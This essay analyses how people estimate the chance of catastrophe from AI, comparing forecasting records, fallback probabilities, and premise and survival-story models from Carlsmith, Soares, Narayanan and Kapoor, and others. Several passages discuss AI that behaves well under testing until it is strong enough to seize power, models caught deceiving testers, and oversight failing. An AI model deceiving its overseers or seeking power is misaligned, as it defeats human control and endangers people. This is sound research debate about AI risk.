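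A defender of the anthropic shadow would object to counting planets in this way, arguing that observers should take their own survival for granted and ask only how often survivors find no crater. Survivors find no crater 99.5% of the time on quiet planets and 91% of the time on dangerous ones, so finding none raises the probability of a quiet planet from 50% to just 52%. The two sides disagree about whether being alive is itself evidence of having lived somewhere safe, and philosophers have not settled the question.

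Even if survival counts as evidence, the failed predictions of extinction show less than their number suggests. Suppose there were 100 independent predictions. If each had a 5% chance of being right, humanity would have had only a 0.6% chance of outliving them all, so the record is good evidence that such predictions are right less than 5% of the time. But if each had a 0.1% chance, humanity would have had a 90% chance of outliving all 100, so the record is little help in telling a 0.1% chance from zero.

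### Warnings about smaller harms

Survival bias mostly disappears when people warn about harms that would leave plenty of survivors to check the result. The European Environment Agency reviewed such warnings in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). The first volume (2001) covered only warnings that governments ignored and should have heeded. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

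In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm, using a literature search and interviews with experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose it. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale they borrowed from climate science. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then national agencies, then journal articles.

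| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The swine flu alarm led to the most deaths. A new strain infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them, so the American government set out to vaccinate the entire population. It had vaccinated 40 million people when it suspended the programme, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. Six of those patients had died. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still thought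 the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

The review concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Its count of four false alarms in 88 cases depends on the counting rules. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but the review left it out of the four because no regulator acted on it. That rule makes sense for measuring how often regulators overreact, but anyone asking how reliable warnings are should count the MMR case as a failure. Looking only at real risks and the four false alarms, 28 of 32 warnings were right, or 88%. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also false, the share falls to 65%, and if the undecided cases turn out to be false as well, it falls to 37%.

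Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised the journal article behind the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He welcomed the idea of checking the record but thought the article used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" even where nobody had shown any harm. He has a point, since the list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators classify as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

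The review began with alarms that critics had singled out as false, so false alarms are probably overrepresented, but it also misses alarms that everyone has forgotten. It therefore can't give a success rate for warnings in general, and it can't show that false alarms are rarer than neglected dangers, because nobody collected the two by the same method. Still, the review counted about a third of the supposed false alarms as real risks, which is a good reason to check the entries on any list of past technology panics before drawing conclusions from it.

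These failed predictions don't give us a probability of AI catastrophe. A warning about a sweetener is an imperfect comparison because regulators can test the sweetener on rats, and nearly everyone would survive a mistake about its safety.

### Forecasts of slow progress

Predictions about AI have failed in both directions. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s many specialists in speech technology, himself included, thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they went on saying so for decades. It took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. Bill Gates at various times expected speech recognition to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Anyone judging later forecasts of rapid progress by that record would have had good reason to doubt them.

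More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters (generalists with top records in past tournaments) and subject experts about dangers to humanity and about nearer-term events. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

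| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% probability sometimes happen. These four results also all reflect the same surge in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The forecasters overestimated progress in at least one other technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

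Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed a rate of $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though nobody had yet formally validated the result.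 By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued since early 2025 that very capable AI might be close. Other forecasts from the same period look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median predictions were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on a test of hacking skill. Todd also points out that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

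People who were wrong about the speed of AI can seem wrong to think it safe as well, and some have come to that conclusion about themselves. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a commentator who had earlier played down the danger says he is a lot more worried than he was three years ago, and begins his explanation with what he got wrong about language models.

How much such an error should change a risk estimate depends on what the estimate was based on. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 10% chance that AI able to overpower humanity would exist by 2050, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it did. Their overall estimate was 0.2%. If progress since then persuades them to raise the 10% to 80%, the overall estimate becomes 1.6%, eight times as high. But even if they became certain that such AI would exist by 2050, the overall estimate could not exceed 2% unless they also raised the chance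 that it would cause a catastrophe.

Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about that second number. Rapid progress could raise it by leaving people less time to notice and correct faults. But AI has become far more capable than most forecasters expected without causing a catastrophe, which should lower the number a little for anyone who had expected disaster at today's level of ability. People who thought AI was safe because it would remain weak have lost their main reason for thinking so, unlike those who expected humans to keep control of powerful systems.

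In the 2022 tournament, experts missed by less than superforecasters on AI progress and had also put the risk of extinction from AI higher. Among individual participants, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy across all 38 questions and estimates of long-term risks. Only some of those questions were about AI, so the analysis could have missed a link specific to AI. For now, the scores are not enough to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

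## What an estimate falls back on when the arguments are doubted

Someone can fail to find a flaw in a long argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and still not believe it, because plausible arguments about unprecedented events are often wrong. They then need another probability, for the case in which the argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for combining the two. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

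P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The argument supplies only P(X | A). The default, or fallback, is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, and it has to come from somewhere else.

Ord and colleagues considered scientific reports that find a tiny risk. Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. They gave its argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and gave the disaster a one in a thousand chance of happening if it was. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the fallback estimate used if the argument is flawed.

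The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that top journals do, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. The error may be in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. One analysis behind the Brookhaven collider's safety report used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when researchers noticed that the safety case ignored survival bias. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but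 nobody could have known beforehand that the flaw would be harmless.

Ord and colleagues argued that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though any argument might be wrong. In their example, nobody can describe how dropping a pencil would end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Further independent arguments also reduce the doubt. If two independent safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

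Under the formula, doubting an argument raises a tiny estimate, because almost any fallback is higher, and lowers a very high one, because almost any fallback is lower. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom, someone who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and who falls back on 1% if it isn't, should report 50%.

### When the fallback dominates

Suppose an argument, if sound, would imply a 50% chance of AI catastrophe. Someone's overall estimate then depends on how much they trust the argument and on the probability they would fall back on if it were unsound.

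| Probability that the argument is sound | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 15.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 45% | 47% |

The less people trust the argument, the more their estimates depend on the fallback, which doesn't come from the argument. For people who give the argument a 2% chance of being sound, the higher fallback makes the estimate almost 19 times as high as the lower one does. At 30% it roughly doubles the estimate, and at 90% it hardly changes it.

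The fallback also determines how much a debate about the argument can change an estimate. If trust in the argument rises from 2% to 30%, an estimate with the low fallback becomes about fourteen times as high, while one with the high fallback rises by less than half. Even with the low fallback, mild doubt is not enough to dismiss the argument, because keeping the overall estimate below 0.2% would require being about 99.8% sure that the argument is unsound.

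A fallback estimate needs reasons even if it is called a "default", because an argument can fail in ways that leave very different risks. It may fail because AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, or because the danger is real but has a different cause. Suppose that, if the argument fails, the first case has a 75% chance and leaves a 0.1% risk, while the second has a 25% chance and leaves a 10% risk. The fallback is then about 2.6%, and people can debate the numbers behind it like any others.

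### Gradual change as the default

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explicitly assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough to follow the same patterns "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". By "normal" they mean technologies like electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, partly because factories had to change their layout to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

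They think the same gradual process protects people from AI that pursues the wrong goal. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. An AI might behave well only until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by using other AI to detect it.

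Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription for how to treat AI. Evidence for the description doesn't automatically support the prediction, because slow adoption of today's systems may be weak evidence about more capable ones. They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Gradual change could be the median outcome whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, so their default doesn't by itself give a low number for the formula.

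They call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold. But a speculative risk can still have a probability, as the asteroid's did. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk from AI is zero and a 10% chance that it is 30%, the probability of catastrophe is 3% until someone finds out which figure is right.

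The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes the category itself, noting that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In both cases, the outcome could depend on unknown facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI will pursue goals of its own. The project concedes that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree.

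### Danger as the default

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend the opposite position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die, a thesis segyges quotes in *Counting arguments and AI*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

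The case begins with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Developers don't know how to give a powerful AI a specific goal, and training may leave it with a different one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* restates the next step as the claim that randomly wrong goals would probably be bad enough to cause extinction. Whatever its goal, such an AI could probably use more energy and material, including what people need to live and, as Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, the atoms they are made of.

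*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligence would not leave people the sunlight they need just because the amount is small. It calculates that Earth blocks less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, which is like $77 to a billionaire with $170 billion, and the billionaire still won't give a stranger $77 on request. People also could not trade for the sunlight if the AI could get whatever they offered elsewhere using fewer resources. But this comparison assumes that the AI doesn't care about people at all. If it cared even slightly, it might be willing to leave them such a small share.

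The more basic difficulty is that "most possible goals are deadly" implies "an AI will probably have a deadly goal" only if training picks goals more or less at random. segyges draws a comparison with autocorrect, which has an enormous number of possible outputs but doesn't check them all. Most strings of letters are gibberish, yet a good autocorrect usually produces words. Defenders of the argument point to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten explains the analogy, people know this but mostly don't try to have as many children as possible, so an AI could know what its makers want without wanting it. The example shows that selection can miss its target, but one case can't show how often it does or how bad the result will be.

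Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI is dangerous, so they can't use the same argument to set the fallback estimate that applies if that argument is wrong. If training does not pick goals at random, a high fallback needs other support, such as the risk that people misuse AI. A low fallback based on past technologies has a similar weakness. It makes sense if the argument fails because AI resembles those technologies, but not if AI is something new and the argument was wrong only about AI's goals.

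Each camp accuses the other of assuming the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think that believers in superintelligence assume that intelligence can be measured on one scale, that people can't stop capable systems from acquiring power, and that AI will make high-stakes decisions without human oversight. The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor have no good reason to expect AI's abilities to level off near the human maximum. It also thinks they focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though hospitals may be slow to approve a diagnostic tool. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show AI belongs with past technologies.

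A default estimate is of little use if no evidence can change it. The philosopher Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, saw this danger in Bostrom's case for AI risk. Bostrom argued that testing an AI in a controlled environment might not reveal whether it is safe, because an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop. He called this a "treacherous turn". Danaher compared this to a defence of belief in God, in which some believers say that suffering that seems pointless may not be, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. If either argument is right, people can't infer how things are from how they seem. Under Bayes' rule, if a dangerous AI would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of testing could reduce the estimated risk.

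Danaher thought this could either discredit the argument or make AI even more frightening, since a danger that tests can't reveal is worse than one they can. The likelihood ratio need not be exactly 1, because weak systems may be bad at deceiving testers, researchers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and testers have already caught leading models behaving deceptively. The gradual-change view could become just as hard to refute if its supporters treated every new case of deception as one more engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reduce this risk by making predictions that could prove wrong, such as that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. According to a comment in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out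 of the box in 2025 or 2026.

### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts this style of argument. He wrote in 2023 that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. He thought people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together. This is a reason to trust arguments for doom less, but it doesn't supply a default to fall back on.

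Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to say that nobody has any idea what will happen and conclude that everything will be fine. Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument and tested each attempt on the imaginary case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

Someone who doubts the arguments about AI risk could fall back on one of three defaults, but each has a problem. The first is to assume that the base rate of human extinction is so low that only strong evidence could overcome it. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and for AI one has to choose between classes such as inventions and more intelligent successor species. The second is to count extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes and give it a 1% chance. By that method, one could lower the estimated danger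 from an alien starship by inventing more stories about it, for example that the aliens are missionaries or want to buy uranium. The third is to treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, when nobody had yet studied the question.

His objection to counting outcomes also applies to counting goals. A list of possible goals, like a list of stories about aliens, supports a probability only if there is some reason to give each item a particular weight. Anyone who rejects one count for that reason should be suspicious of the other.

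Alexander said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was "are bloxors greeblic?", a question people know nothing about. The rule gives inconsistent answers when it is applied separately to competing outcomes. If AI could lead to extinction, permanent loss of control or a flourishing future, giving each a 50% chance makes the total 150%. Alexander didn't use the rule for his own 33% estimate of extinction from AI, which he said came from thinking about the question at length.

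Cowen's argument is easier to defend as advice. He thought that going ahead with fire had been good on balance, even though nobody could predict the results, and that society should go ahead with AI too. This could be right even if the risk is substantial, provided the expected benefits are large enough, so the argument doesn't show that the risk is low.

The reverse argument, "we cannot know, so assume the worst", is no better. Nobody would conclude from total ignorance about the starship that it will certainly kill everyone. In the formula, assuming the worst means a fallback of 100%, which has the absurd consequence that people who trust the argument for danger less end up with higher estimates of the risk. If the argument implies a 50% risk when sound, someone who gives it a 30% chance of being sound would put the risk of catastrophe at 85%, and someone who gives it a 2% chance would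 put the risk at 99%. Assuming that everything is fine means a fallback of zero, and the estimates are then 15% and 1%. Even with this fallback, the estimate is zero only if the argument is certainly wrong.

A reader on Astral Codex Ten called the dispute over which side may treat its own position as the default until proved wrong "null hypothesis football". The AI Futures Project uses Covid to show what is wrong with waiting for proof. In early March 2020, Cowen described people he called "base-raters", who accepted that cases were growing exponentially but still thought very bad outcomes unlikely, because most of the world, most of the time, changes slowly. The project admits that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. Covid shows that ignoring unproven dangers can fail badly, but it offers little help in choosing a number for AI,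 because forecasters in 2020 had case counts and a history of pandemics to work with.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

People often respond to forecasts of powerful AI by saying that such a wild claim needs very good evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) tried to work out how good that evidence needs to be. He disclosed that four of the analyses he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he was then co-chief executive. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He estimated a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

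Karnofsky thought that calling a claim "too wild" usually means that some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. If someone says their start-up will be the next Google, a skeptic can point to the huge number of start-ups that never came close. The burden of proof is the gap between that starting probability and the claim. Karnofsky looked for similar ways to make his own claims look unlikely.

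The most demanding default was based on the number of centuries. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in human history, in one sense or another. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, each with an equal chance of being the most important. If civilisation could last for billions of years, that chance falls below one in ten million. Karnofsky replied that humanity might well found a lasting galactic civilisation within the next 100,000 years, which gives each of those centuries about a one in 1,000 chance of being decisive. He admitted that this still left his estimate about a hundred times too high. Raising one in 1,000 to 15% or 30% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. He thought some of that evidence already existed, since the world economy had grown more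 in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

Starting from the history of AI research makes the burden much lighter. One of the Open Philanthropy reports used only the length of time people had been trying to build AGI, the effort they had put in and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. If they had failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely, but the field dated only from 1956. The report's best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. To move from 20% to Karnofsky's two in three takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8. (The report's figures are for AGI, and he thought that transformative AI might come without it.)

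What economic history suggests about AI depends on how far back one looks. Growth of a few per cent a year for two centuries makes an AI-driven explosion look improbable, and Karnofsky said this made him sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and extending that trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky also objected to rules that dismiss every claim of enormous importance, because some people presumably do live in the most important century, and such a rule would reliably lead them to think they don't.

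In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky explained that analyses like the one based on the history of AI research were mainly meant to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". They rebut it fairly well for the arrival of transformative AI, but they don't reduce the burden of showing that it would be catastrophic. He thought that, if such AI arrived, there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. That figure isn't an estimate of catastrophe, because it included worlds run by digital people as well as by misaligned AI.

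### Where the camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two other contributors to AI 2027. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They all agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that in that case their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

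The default of gradual change therefore depends on how soon strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to develop through long use in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They don't expect a laboratory to produce it simply by making existing models larger. The AI 2027 group thought AI would more likely than not fully automate AI research within a decade. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results from 2026 that Todd describes already make that forecast look too cautious.

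The joint statement also says that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this as a rule for how to act and still expect gradual change. They think that methods of control other than alignment will help manage AI's effects, whereas the AI 2027 group expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. So even someone who is sure that strong AGI is coming soon has to judge how well people could control it before choosing a fallback.

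## How the list of steps changes the answer

Someone who wants a more detailed estimate can list the steps that lead to catastrophe, or to survival, give each step a probability and multiply. This builds in a default, because any future missing from the list still has to count as either catastrophe or survival. Suppose a person has no idea how likely any step is and gives each one 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Their estimate then depends entirely on which list they use.

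| List | Chance of catastrophe | Default for other futures |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six premises to be true | 1.6% | A catastrophe without one of the premises counts as survival |
| Catastrophe needs four safeguards to fail | 6.25% | Survival for any other reason counts as catastrophe |
| Survival needs four things to go right | 93.75% | Survival without one of the four counts as catastrophe |

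The first two figures are 0.5⁶ and 0.5⁴, and the third is 1 − 0.5⁴. The highest is 60 times the lowest, although the person knows equally little about AI in all three cases.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that takes power nobody meant it to have. The estimate concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Each probability in the table assumes the premises above it are true.

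| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
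| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the exact number. When he entered low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith also warned that the number of premises might affect the answer. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Even someone who gives each of the six premises 90% ends up at 53%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People may also rate later premises too low because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. But Carlsmith added that a short list can hide how many things have to happen, and that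 some outcomes do require many.

Carlsmith's estimate is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because one could happen even if not all six premises were true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He thought the premises captured most of his uncertainty, and said he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

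To check for these effects, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This is a weak check, because he had tried to make his numbers agree across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

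### Survival as the outcome with many conditions

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put his own numbers into the three-premise version. He chose 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought that was a bit too low. Since he and Carlsmith used the same list, the gap between 5% and 77% comes from their views about AI.

Soares also objected to the list, noting that three premises push an undecided person towards 12.5%, while six push them towards 1.5%. He didn't think shortening the list was enough. He proposed writing a second list, of everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, and then reconciling the two.

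Soares sorts these conditions into three groups. Somebody must have a workable way to use AI to prevent disaster and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment. The organisation that builds the AI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one and act on it under pressure.

Carlsmith replied that the estimate from a list of survival conditions depends mostly on whether survival requires every item. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the alignment problem. He also denied that using three premises artificially lowered the estimate, because people have to build the AI, fail to align it and then die as a result. His objection to the survival list is sound, because the list makes survival look too unlikely if humanity can do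 without some of the conditions. But his own premises have a similar weakness, since they leave out some routes to catastrophe.

Soares grants that his conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one of them would probably meet the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each of four conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is 33%, compared with 6.25% if they were independent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 93.75% to 67%. The same correlation raises the estimate based on four safeguards to 33% and the estimate based on six premises to 27%. The highest of the three estimates is then only two and a half times the lowest.

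Multiplying is still correct in this example, but 50% is the wrong number for the later steps. If the first condition holds, humanity is probably competent, so the second has an 82% chance of holding, and if both hold, the third has an 89% chance. Someone who uses 50% for every step makes the mistake Carlsmith described of not taking the earlier steps into account.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, started from the ways humanity might survive. They are philosophers, and they considered four:

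- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They wanted to put the "burden of proof on risk-skeptics", who usually only have to criticise other people's stories of destruction. They argued that stories of survival can be just as speculative. Rapid progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau, and a ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. AI and people may compete for resources, which makes alignment harder. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for thousands of years, because even small risks add up over that time.

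The table shows what they calculated for people with different outlooks. Each probability of survival assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
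| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of catastrophe is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, but their chances of survival differ by a factor of only 2.9. Cappelen and colleagues thought the strong optimist's numbers were unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. They pointed out that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

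These estimates aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which cover the period to 2070 and only AI that seeks power for itself. Cappelen and colleagues looked thousands of years ahead and included misuse by terrorists. They counted extinction, a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy, but not AI merely holding political power.

The survival-story approach has a new starting point, but it still multiplies the probabilities of failure. Denying any of Carlsmith's premises gives a reason for survival, so his argument can also be read as a list of safeguards that must all fail. An undecided person who gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance gets a risk of 6.25%, and each further story at 50% halves the estimate. The burden of proof shifts only in how people treat a claim that nobody has defended. Rejecting all of Carlsmith's premises gives a risk of zero, while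 rejecting all four survival stories gives 100%.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), reads the model as assuming from the start that powerful AI will destroy humanity. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), draws the more even-handed lesson that neither side may treat its view as true until someone disproves it. Dung's reading fits the arithmetic better, because nothing in the model justifies starting each survival story at a probability of zero.

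### Upper and lower bounds

Dung's main objection is that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. For instance, many powerful AI systems with different goals might prevent one another from taking over, so humanity could survive even if humans weren't overseeing them and many were misaligned. An estimate that overlooks such cases is too high, so Dung treats the survival stories as an upper bound on the risk. Lists of premises for catastrophe give a lower bound, because they overlook other ways catastrophe could happen.

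He recommends making both kinds of estimate. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong. This test is useful, but both bounds depend on the probabilities people assign, and a list of premises doesn't give a true lower bound if those probabilities are too high. The two estimates must also cover the same outcome and period. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% do not, so they don't show that the risk lies between those figures.

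Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth story. They agreed that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but doubted that the bound was much too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might prevent it, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. It would be unusual for something else to keep the friend away. This comparison is too favourable to their method, because people know from experience why friends usually miss parties, but nobody has similar experience of the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

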